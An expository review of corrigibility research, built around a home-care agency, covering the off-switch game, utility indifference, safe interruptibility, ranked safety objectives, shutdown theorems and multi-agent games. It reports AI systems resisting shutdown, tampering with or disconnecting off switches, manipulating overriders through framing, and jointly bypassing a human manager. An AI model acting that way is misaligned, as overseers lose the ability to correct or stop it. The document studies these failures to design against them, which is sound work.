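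The test starts with a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. For each one, it works out whether it would have followed that order if it had been the first it ever received. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it starts acting on its own estimates. If not, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Ten orders from a real person would be weak evidence, because a few mistakes could look like a missing feature, but a false alarm would only make the system obey for longer.

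Another advantage of choosing weights this way is that a wrong value for β doesn't change the robot's choices, because it scales all the weights by the same factor. A wrong β can change the choices of the theoretically optimal robot, which averages over all possible weights.

A system can also adjust how much it learns from each correction. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that estimates how well its model can explain a correction and learns little from one it can't explain. They tested it with 12 people who physically corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. When people corrected something missing from its model, the robot made fewer unwanted changes to the rest of its behaviour than one that learned from every correction equally. When the model included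 what they were correcting, there was no significant difference between the two robots.

The method fails when a known feature happens to explain the correction. In one experiment by Bobu and colleagues, people showed the robot arm how to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from a person, and some of the demonstrations also kept the cup away from a laptop, so it inferred that people cared about the laptop. Similarly, a woman who cancels carers because she doesn't want strangers in the house also saves money each time, so a system that has a feature only for fees will infer that she wants to save money.

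A well-chosen question can distinguish between such explanations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that identifies which features it learned poorly from earlier lessons. It then offers the person two options that differ in those features and says what to focus on. In simulations, this beat a standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, both the targeted questions and the explanations of what to focus on helped. The agency could ask the woman whether she would want the same carer if the night cost nothing. A yes would suggest that the fee was the reason for her choice, and a no would suggest another reason. The method can't ask about a feature that isn't on its list, so the "something else" button should stay.

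### Errors that more evidence does not correct

Some faults survive any number of overrides. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines systems that learn what a human values from her instructions but contain a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models in which a machine helps a human whose goal only she knows.)

In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's values. One system in ten has a reversed sign in its code, so it calculates the −50 as +54. The human's orders can change this faulty system's estimate of which case applies, but it calculates a higher value for the risky action in both, so it takes that action whatever the orders are, even if they are to shut down. The −50 outcome therefore happens in 5%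 of cases and lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the human's average result is negative whatever orders she gives.

Here the system's model of what she values is wrong, so the system draws the wrong conclusion from her behaviour even though that behaviour is perfectly informative. This is a strong reason to make the override binding, because a system can't be relied on to detect a fault in its model by reasoning with that model.

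Carey also shows how a broken model could pass a test like the one proposed by Milli and colleagues. Suppose a system can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. If the human chooses the good one every time, the system predicts her choices perfectly but then takes the bad one itself. The agency would have this problem if it recorded only "carer accepted" and the woman had accepted only women. Its system would predict every acceptance correctly and then send a man.

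### Corrections meant to teach

The overrides discussed so far have each been a reaction to one proposal. People who know that a system is learning may also choose their corrections to influence what it learns. For example, the woman might cancel tonight's carer, whom she could have tolerated, so that the agency stops sending people without phoning first.

A system can be much easier to correct if it expects people to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human wants one of two shapes, either with both remaining blocks at the side or with one at the side and one on top. She wants the first, so she puts her block at the side.

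A robot that reads her block at the side literally assumes that someone building the first shape would always put it there, while someone building the second would do so half the time. Her move therefore doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot began more than two-thirds sure of the second, it still rates the second as more likely, puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. She could not have prevented this with her one block. A robot that expects her to teach infers that she would have put her block on top to signal the second shape, so a block at the side must mean the first. She can then get either shape, whatever probabilities the robot started with.

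The result holds for games in which the human can signal her goal without making it harder to reach, and the researchers tested it only in calculations. It also depends on her using the expected signal. A person who wants the second shape and isn't thinking about the robot will put her block at the side half the time, and the robot will then confidently build the first shape.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had already argued that this second kind of mistake is worse. They prove that a literal robot with a human who teaches does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching with a human who doesn't. The proof assumes that teaching a literal robot never leads to worse results than behaving ordinarily with it. A literal robot is also, by definition, the best partner for someone behaving ordinarily, so a robot that expects teaching can't do better with that person.

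They then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants only collected points, while others knew that a learner would see their route. Robots had to infer from the routes which colours were safe. The literal robot was more accurate when people were not teaching and did no worse when they were. One reason is that not everyone who was told to teach did so in the way the teaching model predicted. That model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did.

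Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This helps when the robot is persistently wrong, as in the block example. But responding strongly to a lesson nobody intended can also make it misread people, and the evidence from real participants favours the literal reading as a default. The agency can largely avoid the choice by asking "Just tonight, or from now on?" when someone cancels. The woman can then teach the system directly, so it doesn't need to guess whether she meant her cancellation as a lesson.

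### Deciding how much to change

The research on corrections mostly concerns one person teaching one robot. It doesn't cover when an override should affect other people, or what to do when the overrider is a proxy, but the same calculations suggest a procedure.

The system should change the decision immediately, before it knows the reason for the override. If the reason is specific to tonight, such as a visiting sister, nothing else should change, and the system should make its usual proposal when the sister leaves.

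The override may also be evidence of the woman's wishes in general. If she cancelled after seeing who would come, when and at what price, the system should update its model of her only as far as the record supports, and change only the part that the override concerns. If she rejected a particular carer, for example, the system should lower its estimate that she wants that carer, but barely change its estimate that she wants company at night. If the system can't explain the override, it should ask her about it before changing anything else.

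Changing the rule for everyone needs evidence from many people, unless an override exposes a fault that plainly affects them all, such as a message showing the wrong price. Suppose the system estimates that each of 200 clients has an 80% chance of wanting a carer, and proposes a carer for each. If overriders block 90% of unwanted carers and 20% of wanted ones, they should override about 68 of the proposals (34%). Random variation would usually leave the number between about 55 and 81, so 75 overrides would be unremarkable, but 100 would mean that something is wrong.

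The agency can't tell from the number of overrides alone what explains them. It would expect a hundred overrides if only 57% of clients wanted a carer, but also if 80% wanted one and overriders blocked 40% of wanted carers instead of 20%, perhaps because the proposals arrived at dinner time. In the first case the agency should propose fewer carers, and in the second it should propose them earlier in the day. Before it changes the rule, it has to ask a sample of these clients to find out which explanation is right. It should also check who did the overriding, because if one case worker cancelled 40 of the carers for the same reason, those 40 overrides are closer to one piece of evidence than to 40.

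To learn from a proxy's override, the system needs a model of what the woman wants and a model of how the proxy decides. Suppose her son cancels every carer to save the fee. Since he would cancel whatever she wanted, his cancellations shouldn't change the system's 20% estimate of the chance that she doesn't want a carer. If the system treated them as typical overrides and multiplied the odds by 4.5 each time, its estimate would reach 96% after three cancellations. It might then stop proposing a carer without anyone having asked her.

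If a son tries to follow his mother's wishes, his decision to block a carer is evidence that she doesn't want that carer. The strength of this evidence grows with how much more often he blocks unwanted carers than wanted ones. What he reports can be stronger evidence than his decision. If he says "she told me she can't sleep with a stranger in the house", the system should record that as her remark, with its date and with him as the source. If he says "it's too expensive", the system should use that to update its model of him, unless he is reporting her view of the cost.

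Keeping the models separate also matters when the proxy changes. If a daughter takes over the power of attorney, the system should keep what it has learned about the woman and learn from scratch how the new proxy decides. If the cancellations then stop although the woman's circumstances haven't changed, they probably reflected the son's preferences, and the agency should review anything it concluded about her preferences from his decisions.

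## Building a system that accepts an override it disagrees with

In the off-switch game, a system has less reason to defer to a human who can err as it becomes more confident, even if that confidence comes from faulty data. If the agency wants every cancellation to take effect, the system has to accept cancellations for some reason other than its own uncertainty.

It is easy to build simple software that accepts an override. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that has no information that people can shut it down and no way to prevent it. It is harder to build a system that accepts an override when the system is capable enough to disable its off switch, mislead the people who control it, or hand its work to another program that has no switch. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents refused to shut down so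 that they could finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow it.

Researchers disagree about how common such resistance would be. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a well-known argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown, on the grounds that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its goals tells us little about what it will do with the goals it has. That is a fair point about predictions, but a designer who wants to guarantee that a particular system won't resist still needs a way to do so.

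### Indifference to being stopped

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person watching an AI while keeping a finger on a detonator. This precaution fails if the AI can take control of the detonator or the person, so he considered making the AI indifferent to detonation instead.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a precise problem. They want a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, makes sure any system it builds also obeys the button, and otherwise does its task well.

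Simply rewarding shutdown doesn't work, because the system may get more reward by preventing or provoking a shutdown request. Suppose it gets 8 points for completing its task and 5 for shutting down on request, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Its expected reward is 6.5. If it can make sure nobody presses the button by giving up 1 point, it will do so, because it then gets 7. If shutting down earns 12 points instead, its expected reward is 10, but it can get 12 by provoking someone into pressing the button.

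Indifference adds a correction that keeps the two cases level. After a press, the system receives

value of shutting down + expected task value without a press − expected value of shutting down.

On average, the system now does equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that such a system follows its shutdown goal after a press, and that it won't accept even a tiny loss on its task to make a press more or less likely. Unlike in the off-switch game, this holds however confident the system is.

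The drawback is that, until someone presses the button, the system acts as if nobody ever will. In one of the paper's examples, a system gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the task is worth 10 without a press. The correction makes a press worth 10 too, so the system builds the arm. A home-care system with this flaw might trigger its own cancellation whenever a night was going badly.

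Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this. They are less hopeful about fixing a second flaw, that an indifferent system will give up nothing to keep its off switch working. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents a later design that meets all five requirements and a sixth that the paper adds, but it also describes a case in which an agent that meets them is still less corrigible than its designer would like.

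### Learning without avoiding interruptions

A system that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions even if nobody gave it a reason to. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and bring it in. These interruptions reduce what the robot earns outside, so it learns to stay indoors.

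The proof uses an even simpler case. An agent can earn a reward of 0.9 per step in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step in a place where somebody might, and each step counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the first place is worth 1.8 in total and the second is worth 2. If the chance of an interruption is at least 50%, the second place is worth at most 1.75, and an agent that counts interruptions as part of its task will never go there.

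Whether interruptions bias what an agent learns depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. Sarsa, a close relative, instead uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if a human forced it. Interruptions therefore lower Sarsa's estimates but leave Q-learning's unbiased in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning ends up acting as if nobody will interrupt it again, and that Sarsa does too after a small change to its update rule.

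The proof assumes a correct reward function, a finite environment in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, and enough uninterrupted exploration. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly without estimating the value of each action. This is a serious gap because developers train many language models with methods of this kind. The result also doesn't cover interruptions an agent should prepare for. If the agency's system goes offline at two every morning, it should arrange cover beforehand, but it won't if it plans as though it will never be interrupted.

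The agency should still let a cancellation change the estimate of the woman's wishes, but it should not score the cancellation as a loss for the system to avoid.

### Ranking correction above the task

Another approach gives the system several objectives in order of priority. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five:

1. wait for the human when waiting is possible;
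2. keep the off switch working;
3. say only what is true;
4. avoid actions that close off future options;
5. do the task.

The system adds up its weighted scores on the five objectives, with weights large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on an objective higher in the list. If the task can add or subtract at most 30 points, weights of 124, 63, 62, 61 and 1 meet the paper's conditions, provided that the smallest breach of the fourth objective lowers its score by a full point. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective and acting without approval scores −1. With the weight of 124, acting therefore scores 248 points lower than waiting, while the task can make a difference of at most 60.

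A small example shows the difference from indifference. Suppose the agency's system sends the night's bookings to a dispatch program and can choose whether to connect that program to the cancel button. Leaving out the connection saves 0.1. If someone then cancels, the carer comes anyway, which scores −100 under the shutdown goal.

| | Button connected | Button not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Task value if nobody cancels | 9 | 9.1 |
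| Shutdown value if someone cancels | 0 | −100 |
| Correction added by indifference | +9 | +109.1 |
| Indifferent system's total if someone cancels | 9 | 9.1 |
| Ranked system's score for keeping the switch working | 0 | −1 |

The indifferent system leaves the button unconnected because it then gets 9.1 instead of 9, whether or not anyone cancels. A larger penalty wouldn't help, since the correction would grow by the same amount. The ranked system connects the button, because leaving it unconnected would lose 63 points on its second objective to gain 0.1 on its fifth.

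Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy for such a system is always to wait, preserve the switch and tell the truth, no matter how confident the system is or how often the human errs. If the system has learned its objectives imperfectly, the chance of a failure grows at most in proportion to the learning error.

The guarantee has two practical drawbacks. The system waits for approval whenever it can, and switching itself off scores as badly as acting. It would ask the woman about a carer even if there were only a 2% chance she wanted one, so the agency needs a separate rule for which proposals the system should make.

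The guarantee over many rounds is also very limited. Its conditions can hold only if the system values each round less than a tenth as much as the one before, because otherwise possible future gains could outweigh the safety margins. Few useful systems discount the future that steeply, so an agency planning a month of care would have to rely on the single-round result and check separately that the system doesn't accept a breach tonight in exchange for gains next week.

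A task with higher stakes than the designer expected can also overwhelm fixed weights. Benavoli and colleagues argue that safety requires "non-Archimedean" utilities, in which no amount of a lower good can outweigh a higher one. The designer then doesn't have to choose weights, but any detectable difference on the first objective decides the matter, even if it comes from a measurement error.

### Leaving some outcomes uncompared

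To find out what any solution must give up, Thornley proves three theorems about agents that meet some modest-looking conditions. In outline, an agent that prefers the shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. Agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

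A designer who wants to be sure an agent leaves the button alone must therefore break at least one of the conditions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists six assumptions, including that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with its button. Nayebi's second objective breaks this assumption because it penalises the interference itself.

Another possibility is an agent whose preferences have gaps. If someone is indifferent between two jobs, an extra £10 a year for one of them settles the choice. If she can't compare them, because one offers security and the other adventure, the £10 doesn't settle it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An indifferent system needs a correction that keeps the two cases exactly equal in value, whereas a preferential gap remains even if one case becomes slightly better.

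According to Agrawal and colleagues, one of Thornley's later proposals is an agent that has preferences only between sequences of events of the same length. Suppose the home-care system would lose an hour's work by blocking the cancel button. Whether it runs for one night or seven, it does better without that loss. The only benefit of blocking is a longer run, which the system doesn't prefer to a shorter one, so the lost hour gives it a reason to leave the button alone.

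However, the gap doesn't give the system a reason to protect the button. If leaving the dispatch program unconnected saves 0.1 whatever the length of the run, the system will leave it unconnected. It is also unclear which gaps developers can train into a system without making it less useful. Thornley briefly reviewed his theorems' conditions and found none for which it was clear both that a useful agent could be trained to violate it and that violating it would keep the agent shutdownable.

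### Learning when to act and when to ask

The designs described so far change the system's goals. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, leave an already trained system unchanged and add a layer of control around it. At each step, the system chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. If the system asks while the human is overseeing, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the system's proposed action goes ahead.

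The system and the human both learn from experience when to involve the human. Overman and Bayati prove that if the rewards have a certain shared structure and asking is a burden, the human does not lose when the system gains by acting more independently. In their first test, the original system took a short route through lava. The human did not know the goal and could only pick at random among the moves that avoided the lava. The system learned to ask near the lava, the human learned to oversee there, and they reached the goal without any violations. In a second test, two language models played the two roles in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and the method reduced safety violations.

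The guarantee holds only if the designer sets the rewards to fit the theorem's assumptions, and it covers only the human in the game. If the woman's son plays that role, he is guaranteed not to be worse off when the system acts more independently, but the guarantee applies to his mother only if his rewards match hers.

Overman and Bayati deliberately don't let anyone override the system when it chooses to act, because they want to study what makes it ask voluntarily. Their method can therefore reduce the number of decisions that need an override, but it doesn't make a system accept one.

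*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also describes a system that hands over control, but in unfamiliar situations. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it initially assigns some probability to a very large loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, trying something new offers little gain and risks a large loss. When the value the system predicts falls to −1, a trusted mentor takes over. If L is 99 and the system otherwise expects the maximum reward of 1, a 2% chance of lasting loss is enough to trigger the handover (0.98 − 1.98 = −1).

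They prove that the system eventually does about as well as its best mentor and that, with high enough L, it won't trigger certain simply described events unless a mentor has already done so. The proofs concern an ideal learner that no computer could run in full. The method also offers little protection from mistakes the system has made before. If it has sent unwanted carers for months without a bad reward, it has no reason to hand over control.

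To make an override binding, the agency needs a control that doesn't depend on the system's choices. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that regulators can't rely on a stop from inside a capable system, and should require permissions that limit in advance what it can do and external controls that work without its cooperation. For example, the agency could keep the woman's door code in a separate program that releases the code only if someone has approved the visit and nobody has cancelled it.

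### Influencing the overrider

A system that never tampers with its off switch can still avoid overrides by influencing the person who would use the switch. It could leave out a fact, choose a flattering description, or gradually change what she wants.

Suppose the agency scores its system on how many proposals clients accept, and the system can choose between two messages. If it asks "Would you like a carer tonight, or would you rather be alone?", the woman refuses 10% of the carers she wants and accepts 10% of those she doesn't. If it asks "Shall we keep you safe tonight?", she refuses 2% of the carers she wants and accepts 60% of those she doesn't. A system trained on acceptances will learn to send the second message, which raises acceptances from 74% to 90% but lowers the average value to her from 6.6 to 4.2.

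Soares and colleagues object to the obvious remedy, a penalty for manipulation, because a system that still gains by misleading people will look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They would prefer a design that gives the system no reason to mislead people. Removing acceptances from the agency's score would be a first step toward such a design.

Nayebi's third objective rules out false statements, but it doesn't rule out selective framing. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the two figures meant the same thing. A truthful system could still steer someone towards a particular answer by choosing which figure to give. Indifference and preferential gaps are meant to remove the incentive to influence a shutdown,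 but they don't remove the incentive to influence which carer the woman asks for.

Agency staff should therefore write the wording themselves and test more than one version. If a client's answer changes with the wording, the system should treat her wish as uncertain.

Slower influence is harder to judge. Kanwal and Tran argue that people partly form their preferences through the systems they use, and cite evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their first preference was weak. After ten nights with a carer, the woman might want one because she has found she sleeps better, or because she has stopped imagining an evening alone. Kanwal and Tran would accept changes that a person endorses on reflection. To help her reflect, the agency should keep its estimate from before the first visit and have someone with no stake in the bookings ask her whether she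 is glad of the change.

### When several systems act together

Systems that would each accept correction when acting alone may not accept it when acting as a group. Agrawal and colleagues show this with two systems that each control an advertising campaign. A marketing manager can stop either campaign, and each system can wait for her decision, cancel its campaign, or launch it regardless of her decision. The manager knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes chooses badly.

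Each system estimates that its own campaign is worth 0.48 and the other's is worth −0.48. Given how uncertain they are and how often the manager errs, either system would wait if the other were switched off. But if both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. A system that waits risks the manager approving only the other campaign, which by its estimate would lose money.

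If the second system waits, the first system's expected value is 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting, so it launches. The second system's expected value is then 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. The first still does better by launching (−0.10) than by waiting (−0.18). Both therefore bypass the manager, although each would have a higher expected value if both waited (0.39 for the first and 0.40 for the second).

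Agrawal and colleagues prove that the failure cannot occur if the combined value of the systems' actions is the sum of their separate values. In that case, any number of systems that would each wait alone also wait together. Even a small departure from that sum can change the result. In one example, a system waits if it expects its action to be worth no more than 0.5. It expects 0.4 from acting alone, but a bonus of 0.15 when both systems act raises this to 0.55, so it stops waiting if the other acts.

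Effects in home care often overlap. An overnight carer and a bedroom fall alarm each make the woman safer, but the alarm adds less if a carer is there. The model covers systems that choose at the same moment and can't communicate, so a carer system and an alarm system that share their plans might do better, or might fail in new ways.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) reports another surprising effect in a similar model, where a system sometimes became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational. An agency therefore can't infer how two systems will behave together from tests of each one alone. Ranked objectives should be less vulnerable to the problem in the advertising example, because each system's first priority is to wait, whatever the other does. However, Nayebi's proofs don't cover independent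 systems that interact.

### What a binding override costs

A system must obey a binding override even when the person giving it is wrong. Suppose the woman errs 10% of the time, and the system is 98% confident and would still send the carer if her cancellation were only advisory. Making her cancellation binding lowers the expected value by about 0.4 if that confidence is accurate, but raises it by 4.6 if the accurate figure is 80%. The binding override is therefore better if there is more than about a 9% chance that the system is overconfident by that much, which few agencies could rule out.

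The calculation is less favourable to accepting overrides when they come from a son who cancels every carer to save the fee. Obeying him is worth 0 to his mother, while ignoring him is worth 2 even if the system is overconfident. Nayebi proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, so a system can be perfectly corrigible and still leave people worse off. His guarantee of benefit requires an overseer who stops the system whenever stopping looks better for the person on the available information, but the son cancels carers whether or not that looks better for his mother.

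There are still good reasons for the system to obey the son. To resist only bad overrides, it would have to recognise them, and the model it used to judge him could be as faulty as its model of his mother. Garber and colleagues add that the values a system maximises may not capture everything a person cares about, so even a correct calculation could favour the wrong decision.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in scale and in how easily people can correct them. The son affects one woman, and a case worker can question him or ask a court to replace him. A fault in the system could affect every client at once, and a system that resists overrides would also resist attempts to fix the fault. This argument depends on someone noticing what the son is doing, so the system should carry out his cancellations but report the pattern to the case worker.

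The value of a system that accepts overrides also depends on who can issue them. Orseau and Armstrong point out that the aim is to let people interrupt a system in the ways its designers specified, not to let anyone do so at any time. A corrigible system will reliably serve the wrong person if that person controls it, so corrigibility makes the choice of overrider more important.

### Refusing without resisting

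One way to limit the harm from accepting overrides is to require the system to obey every order to stop, but not every other instruction. Suppose the son tells the system to cancel the carer and lock his mother's bedroom door from the outside overnight. The system can cancel the carer but refuse to lock the door. It should say openly that it is refusing and tell the case worker. If the son then shuts it down, it should stay off.

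The case for this distinction is that a system that wrongly refuses leaves a task undone, which a person can usually do another way, while one that wrongly resists a stop keeps acting when nobody can correct it. Nayebi's ranking doesn't determine when a system should refuse, because in its single-round form the human only approves or stops an action the system has proposed.

The agency should let the system refuse only to prevent serious harms that the agency has described in advance. If the system refused whenever it disagreed, every instruction would be merely advice, and if it stopped all work until the son gave in, it would be using refusal to pressure him. The agency should also forbid the system from pretending to comply or doing the task badly on purpose.

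The hardest cases arise when stopping is itself harmful. Soares and colleagues ask whether a system running heavy machinery on a building site should stop immediately, which could endanger people nearby, or finish some work first. A carer halfway through lifting the woman out of bed shouldn't let go because someone has pressed "cancel". The agency has to decide beforehand what stopping means, for instance that the carer settles her safely and then leaves.

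For equipment that someone's life depends on, such as a breathing monitor, the agency could require a second person to confirm a shutdown. This would protect the patient from a careless or malicious overrider without giving the system a veto. But the agency has to set that requirement itself and apply it outside the system, because a system that could add its own delays whenever it expected harm would be resisting the shutdown.

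## Decisions that affect people who want different things

If a system estimates a 60% chance that a woman wants something, asking her can resolve the uncertainty. If it is deciding for ten people, and six want the thing while four don't, asking them won't resolve their disagreement, even if all ten answer clearly.

An average doesn't show whether a system is unsure what one person wants or is deciding for several people who want different things. Suppose a night-time check by a carer, who opens the bedroom door and looks in, is worth +5 to someone who wants it and −10 to someone who doesn't. For one person with a 60% chance of wanting it, the check is worth −1 on average. If six out of ten people want it and four don't, checking everyone is worth −10 in total, which is also an average of −1 each.

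A woman who cancels her own check decides only what happens to her, but a resident who cancels the checks for a whole house also decides for nine other people, most of whom want the checks. Even if she knows her own wishes perfectly, that doesn't give her the authority to override theirs.

The system should estimate separately how likely each person is to want the decision, so that it can distinguish uncertainty about people's wishes from disagreement between them. If asking people moves every estimate close to 0% or 100% and they are still split, more questions about what they want won't resolve the disagreement.

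### Night-time checks in a shared house

Suppose the ten people live in one house and the agency must check either everyone or nobody. The table compares four ways to decide for this house and two variants, with the total value to the residents in brackets.

| Rule | Six gain 5, four lose 10 | Six gain 5, four lose 5 | Nine gain 5, one loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Checks (−10) | Checks (+10) | Checks (+35) |
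| Highest total | No checks (0) | Checks (+10) | Checks (+35) |
| Best result for the worst-off resident | No checks (0) | No checks (0) | No checks (0) |
| A veto for each resident | No checks (0) | No checks (0) | No checks (0) |

A majority vote ignores how much each person gains or loses, so it can approve checks that do more harm than good. The highest-total rule counts these gains and losses, but it requires the agency to compare one person's loss with another's gain, and it can impose a large loss on one resident because nine others each gain a little. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey of how developers fit AI systems to conflicting preferences, notes that the results of adding up people's welfare depend strongly on the formula used.

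A veto protects each resident without anyone having to measure her loss, but it also protects the existing arrangement. If the house already had checks and any resident could veto a change, one of the six could keep the checks going despite a loss of 10 a night.

The best rule depends on the decision. Six residents have no right to decide who opens the other four's bedroom doors, so each resident should be able to veto checks on her own room. No resident has a special claim over the brightness of the corridor lights, so it is reasonable to set it by a vote or by comparing gains and losses.

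### When exemptions settle the conflict

The agency can exempt residents who don't want a check, so that each of the ten decides for herself. If it checks only the six who want it, the total is +30 and nobody loses. That averages 3 per resident, the same as the agency would get on average by asking one person with a 60% chance of wanting a check and following her answer.

This works only if one resident's check doesn't affect the others. Suppose the carer's footsteps and the corridor light wake the four exempt residents. If each of them loses 3, the total falls to +18. If each loses more than 7.5, having no checks is better.

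The conflict returns when residents share bedrooms. Suppose they live in five double rooms, and in two of the rooms one person wants checks and the other doesn't. A check in either of those rooms is worth 5 − 10 = −5. If the agency skips both, the total is +20, and two residents go without checks they want. Residents might swap rooms, but the agency would have to ask about that separately, because someone who dislikes checks may dislike moving even more.

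Some residents also want checks on other people. A woman whose neighbour wanders into her room at night gains little from a check on her own room, so she loses most of what she wanted if the neighbour is exempt.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proved that two requirements that seem natural can conflict. No rule can guarantee, for every possible set of preferences, both that each person has the final say over her own affairs and that it never selects an outcome when everyone prefers another.

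Sen's example has two men, one prudish and one lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread.

- If nobody reads the book, the lewd man's choice about his own reading goes unrespected, because he would rather read it.
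- If the prude reads it, his choice goes unrespected, because he would rather not.
- If the lewd man reads it, both men would prefer that the prude read it instead.

Something similar could happen in the shared house. Suppose the carer has time for only one check. Ruth would like no check, but would rather have one herself than listen to Joan chatting to the carer at two in the morning. Joan would like a check, but would prefer the carer to check on Ruth, who has fallen before. If each woman decides about her own room, the carer visits Joan, although both would rather the carer visited Ruth.

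The paradox arises only when people care about one another's private affairs, and sometimes they can resolve it themselves. Ruth could agree to a check if Joan gives hers up. The system can suggest this, but Ruth has refused a check on her own room, so it shouldn't send the carer to her merely because both women prefer that outcome. Even if she agrees, she should be free to change her mind when the carer arrives. The system should protect her final say over who enters her bedroom, even though this will sometimes leave both women with a result they like less.

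### Why people might misstate their wishes

Suppose the agency asks residents what the checks are worth to them and chooses the option with the highest total. If everyone is honest, the total for checks is −10. If one resident who wants checks reports +16 instead of +5, the total becomes +1 and the house gets checks. The four who object can then exaggerate their losses, and the figures will soon be a poor measure of how the checks affect anyone's nights.

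*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) models a robot that helps several people who want different things. The robot tries to maximise a combined measure of their welfare, such as the sum, but has to infer what each person values from her actions. Each person tries to get the best result for herself, so she may gain by misleading the robot. In the off-switch game, the single human has no reason to do this because she and the robot have the same goal.

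They draw on a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If a procedure doesn't use chance and gives everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, either it allows only two outcomes or one person determines the result. In 1978 Gibbard extended the theorem to procedures that use chance, showing that they must be random mixtures of these two kinds. For example, the agency could draw a resident's name and do what she wants. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but the house would have a 60% chance of getting checks, worth −6 on average.

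A vote between checks and no checks gives nobody a reason to lie, because there are only two outcomes. Adding a third option, a single check at midnight, can give them one. Suppose four residents vote for no checks, four for the midnight check, and two for hourly checks, with the midnight check as their second choice. The two leading options are tied, so a coin toss would decide between them. If one of the two residents who want hourly checks votes for the midnight check instead, it wins outright, which she prefers to risking no checks at all. A system that learned from the votes would wrongly record that only one resident wants hourly checks.

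A person can also mislead a robot that averages what people show it. If nine residents ask for two checks a night and the tenth wants everyone to have three, she can get that result by asking for twelve, because (9 × 2 + 12)/10 = 3. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the most effective way to mislead a robot that uses a common method of learning from demonstrations, so the calculation is not hard enough to prevent this.

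A robot can discourage people from misrepresenting what they want by learning from actions that have real consequences for the person who takes them. A mechanism is called "collegial" if people obtain enough of their reward through their own actions before the robot acts. Suppose three people vote among three options, and one of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One of the others votes for her second choice, and the other votes for her third. If she votes honestly, there is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4, so lying gains her about 0.07. But if she also has to live with the option she votes for, she loses 0.1 by lying, which is more than she gains, so she does better by voting honestly.

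When her own action and the robot's carry equal weight, the share of possible valuations for which lying can benefit her falls from a third to a ninth. Fickinger and colleagues also prove that if the direct consequences matter enough, honesty is always best. The agency could apply this by running a week's trial in which each resident gets the number of checks she asks for, so a resident who asks for twelve a night would have a carer at her door twelve times a night.

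The trial wouldn't restrain a proxy, since a son who asks for twelve checks on his mother doesn't have his own sleep interrupted. It also reveals people's favourite options but not how strongly they prefer them. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total value, although it is neither person's favourite. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, prove that a robot that observes only favourites can keep losing welfare in every round, even if everyone chooses perfectly. Both papers propose a procedure in which people take turns and gain nothing by repeating a choice, so that they reveal their whole ranking. The procedure's guarantee weakens as the number of options grows.

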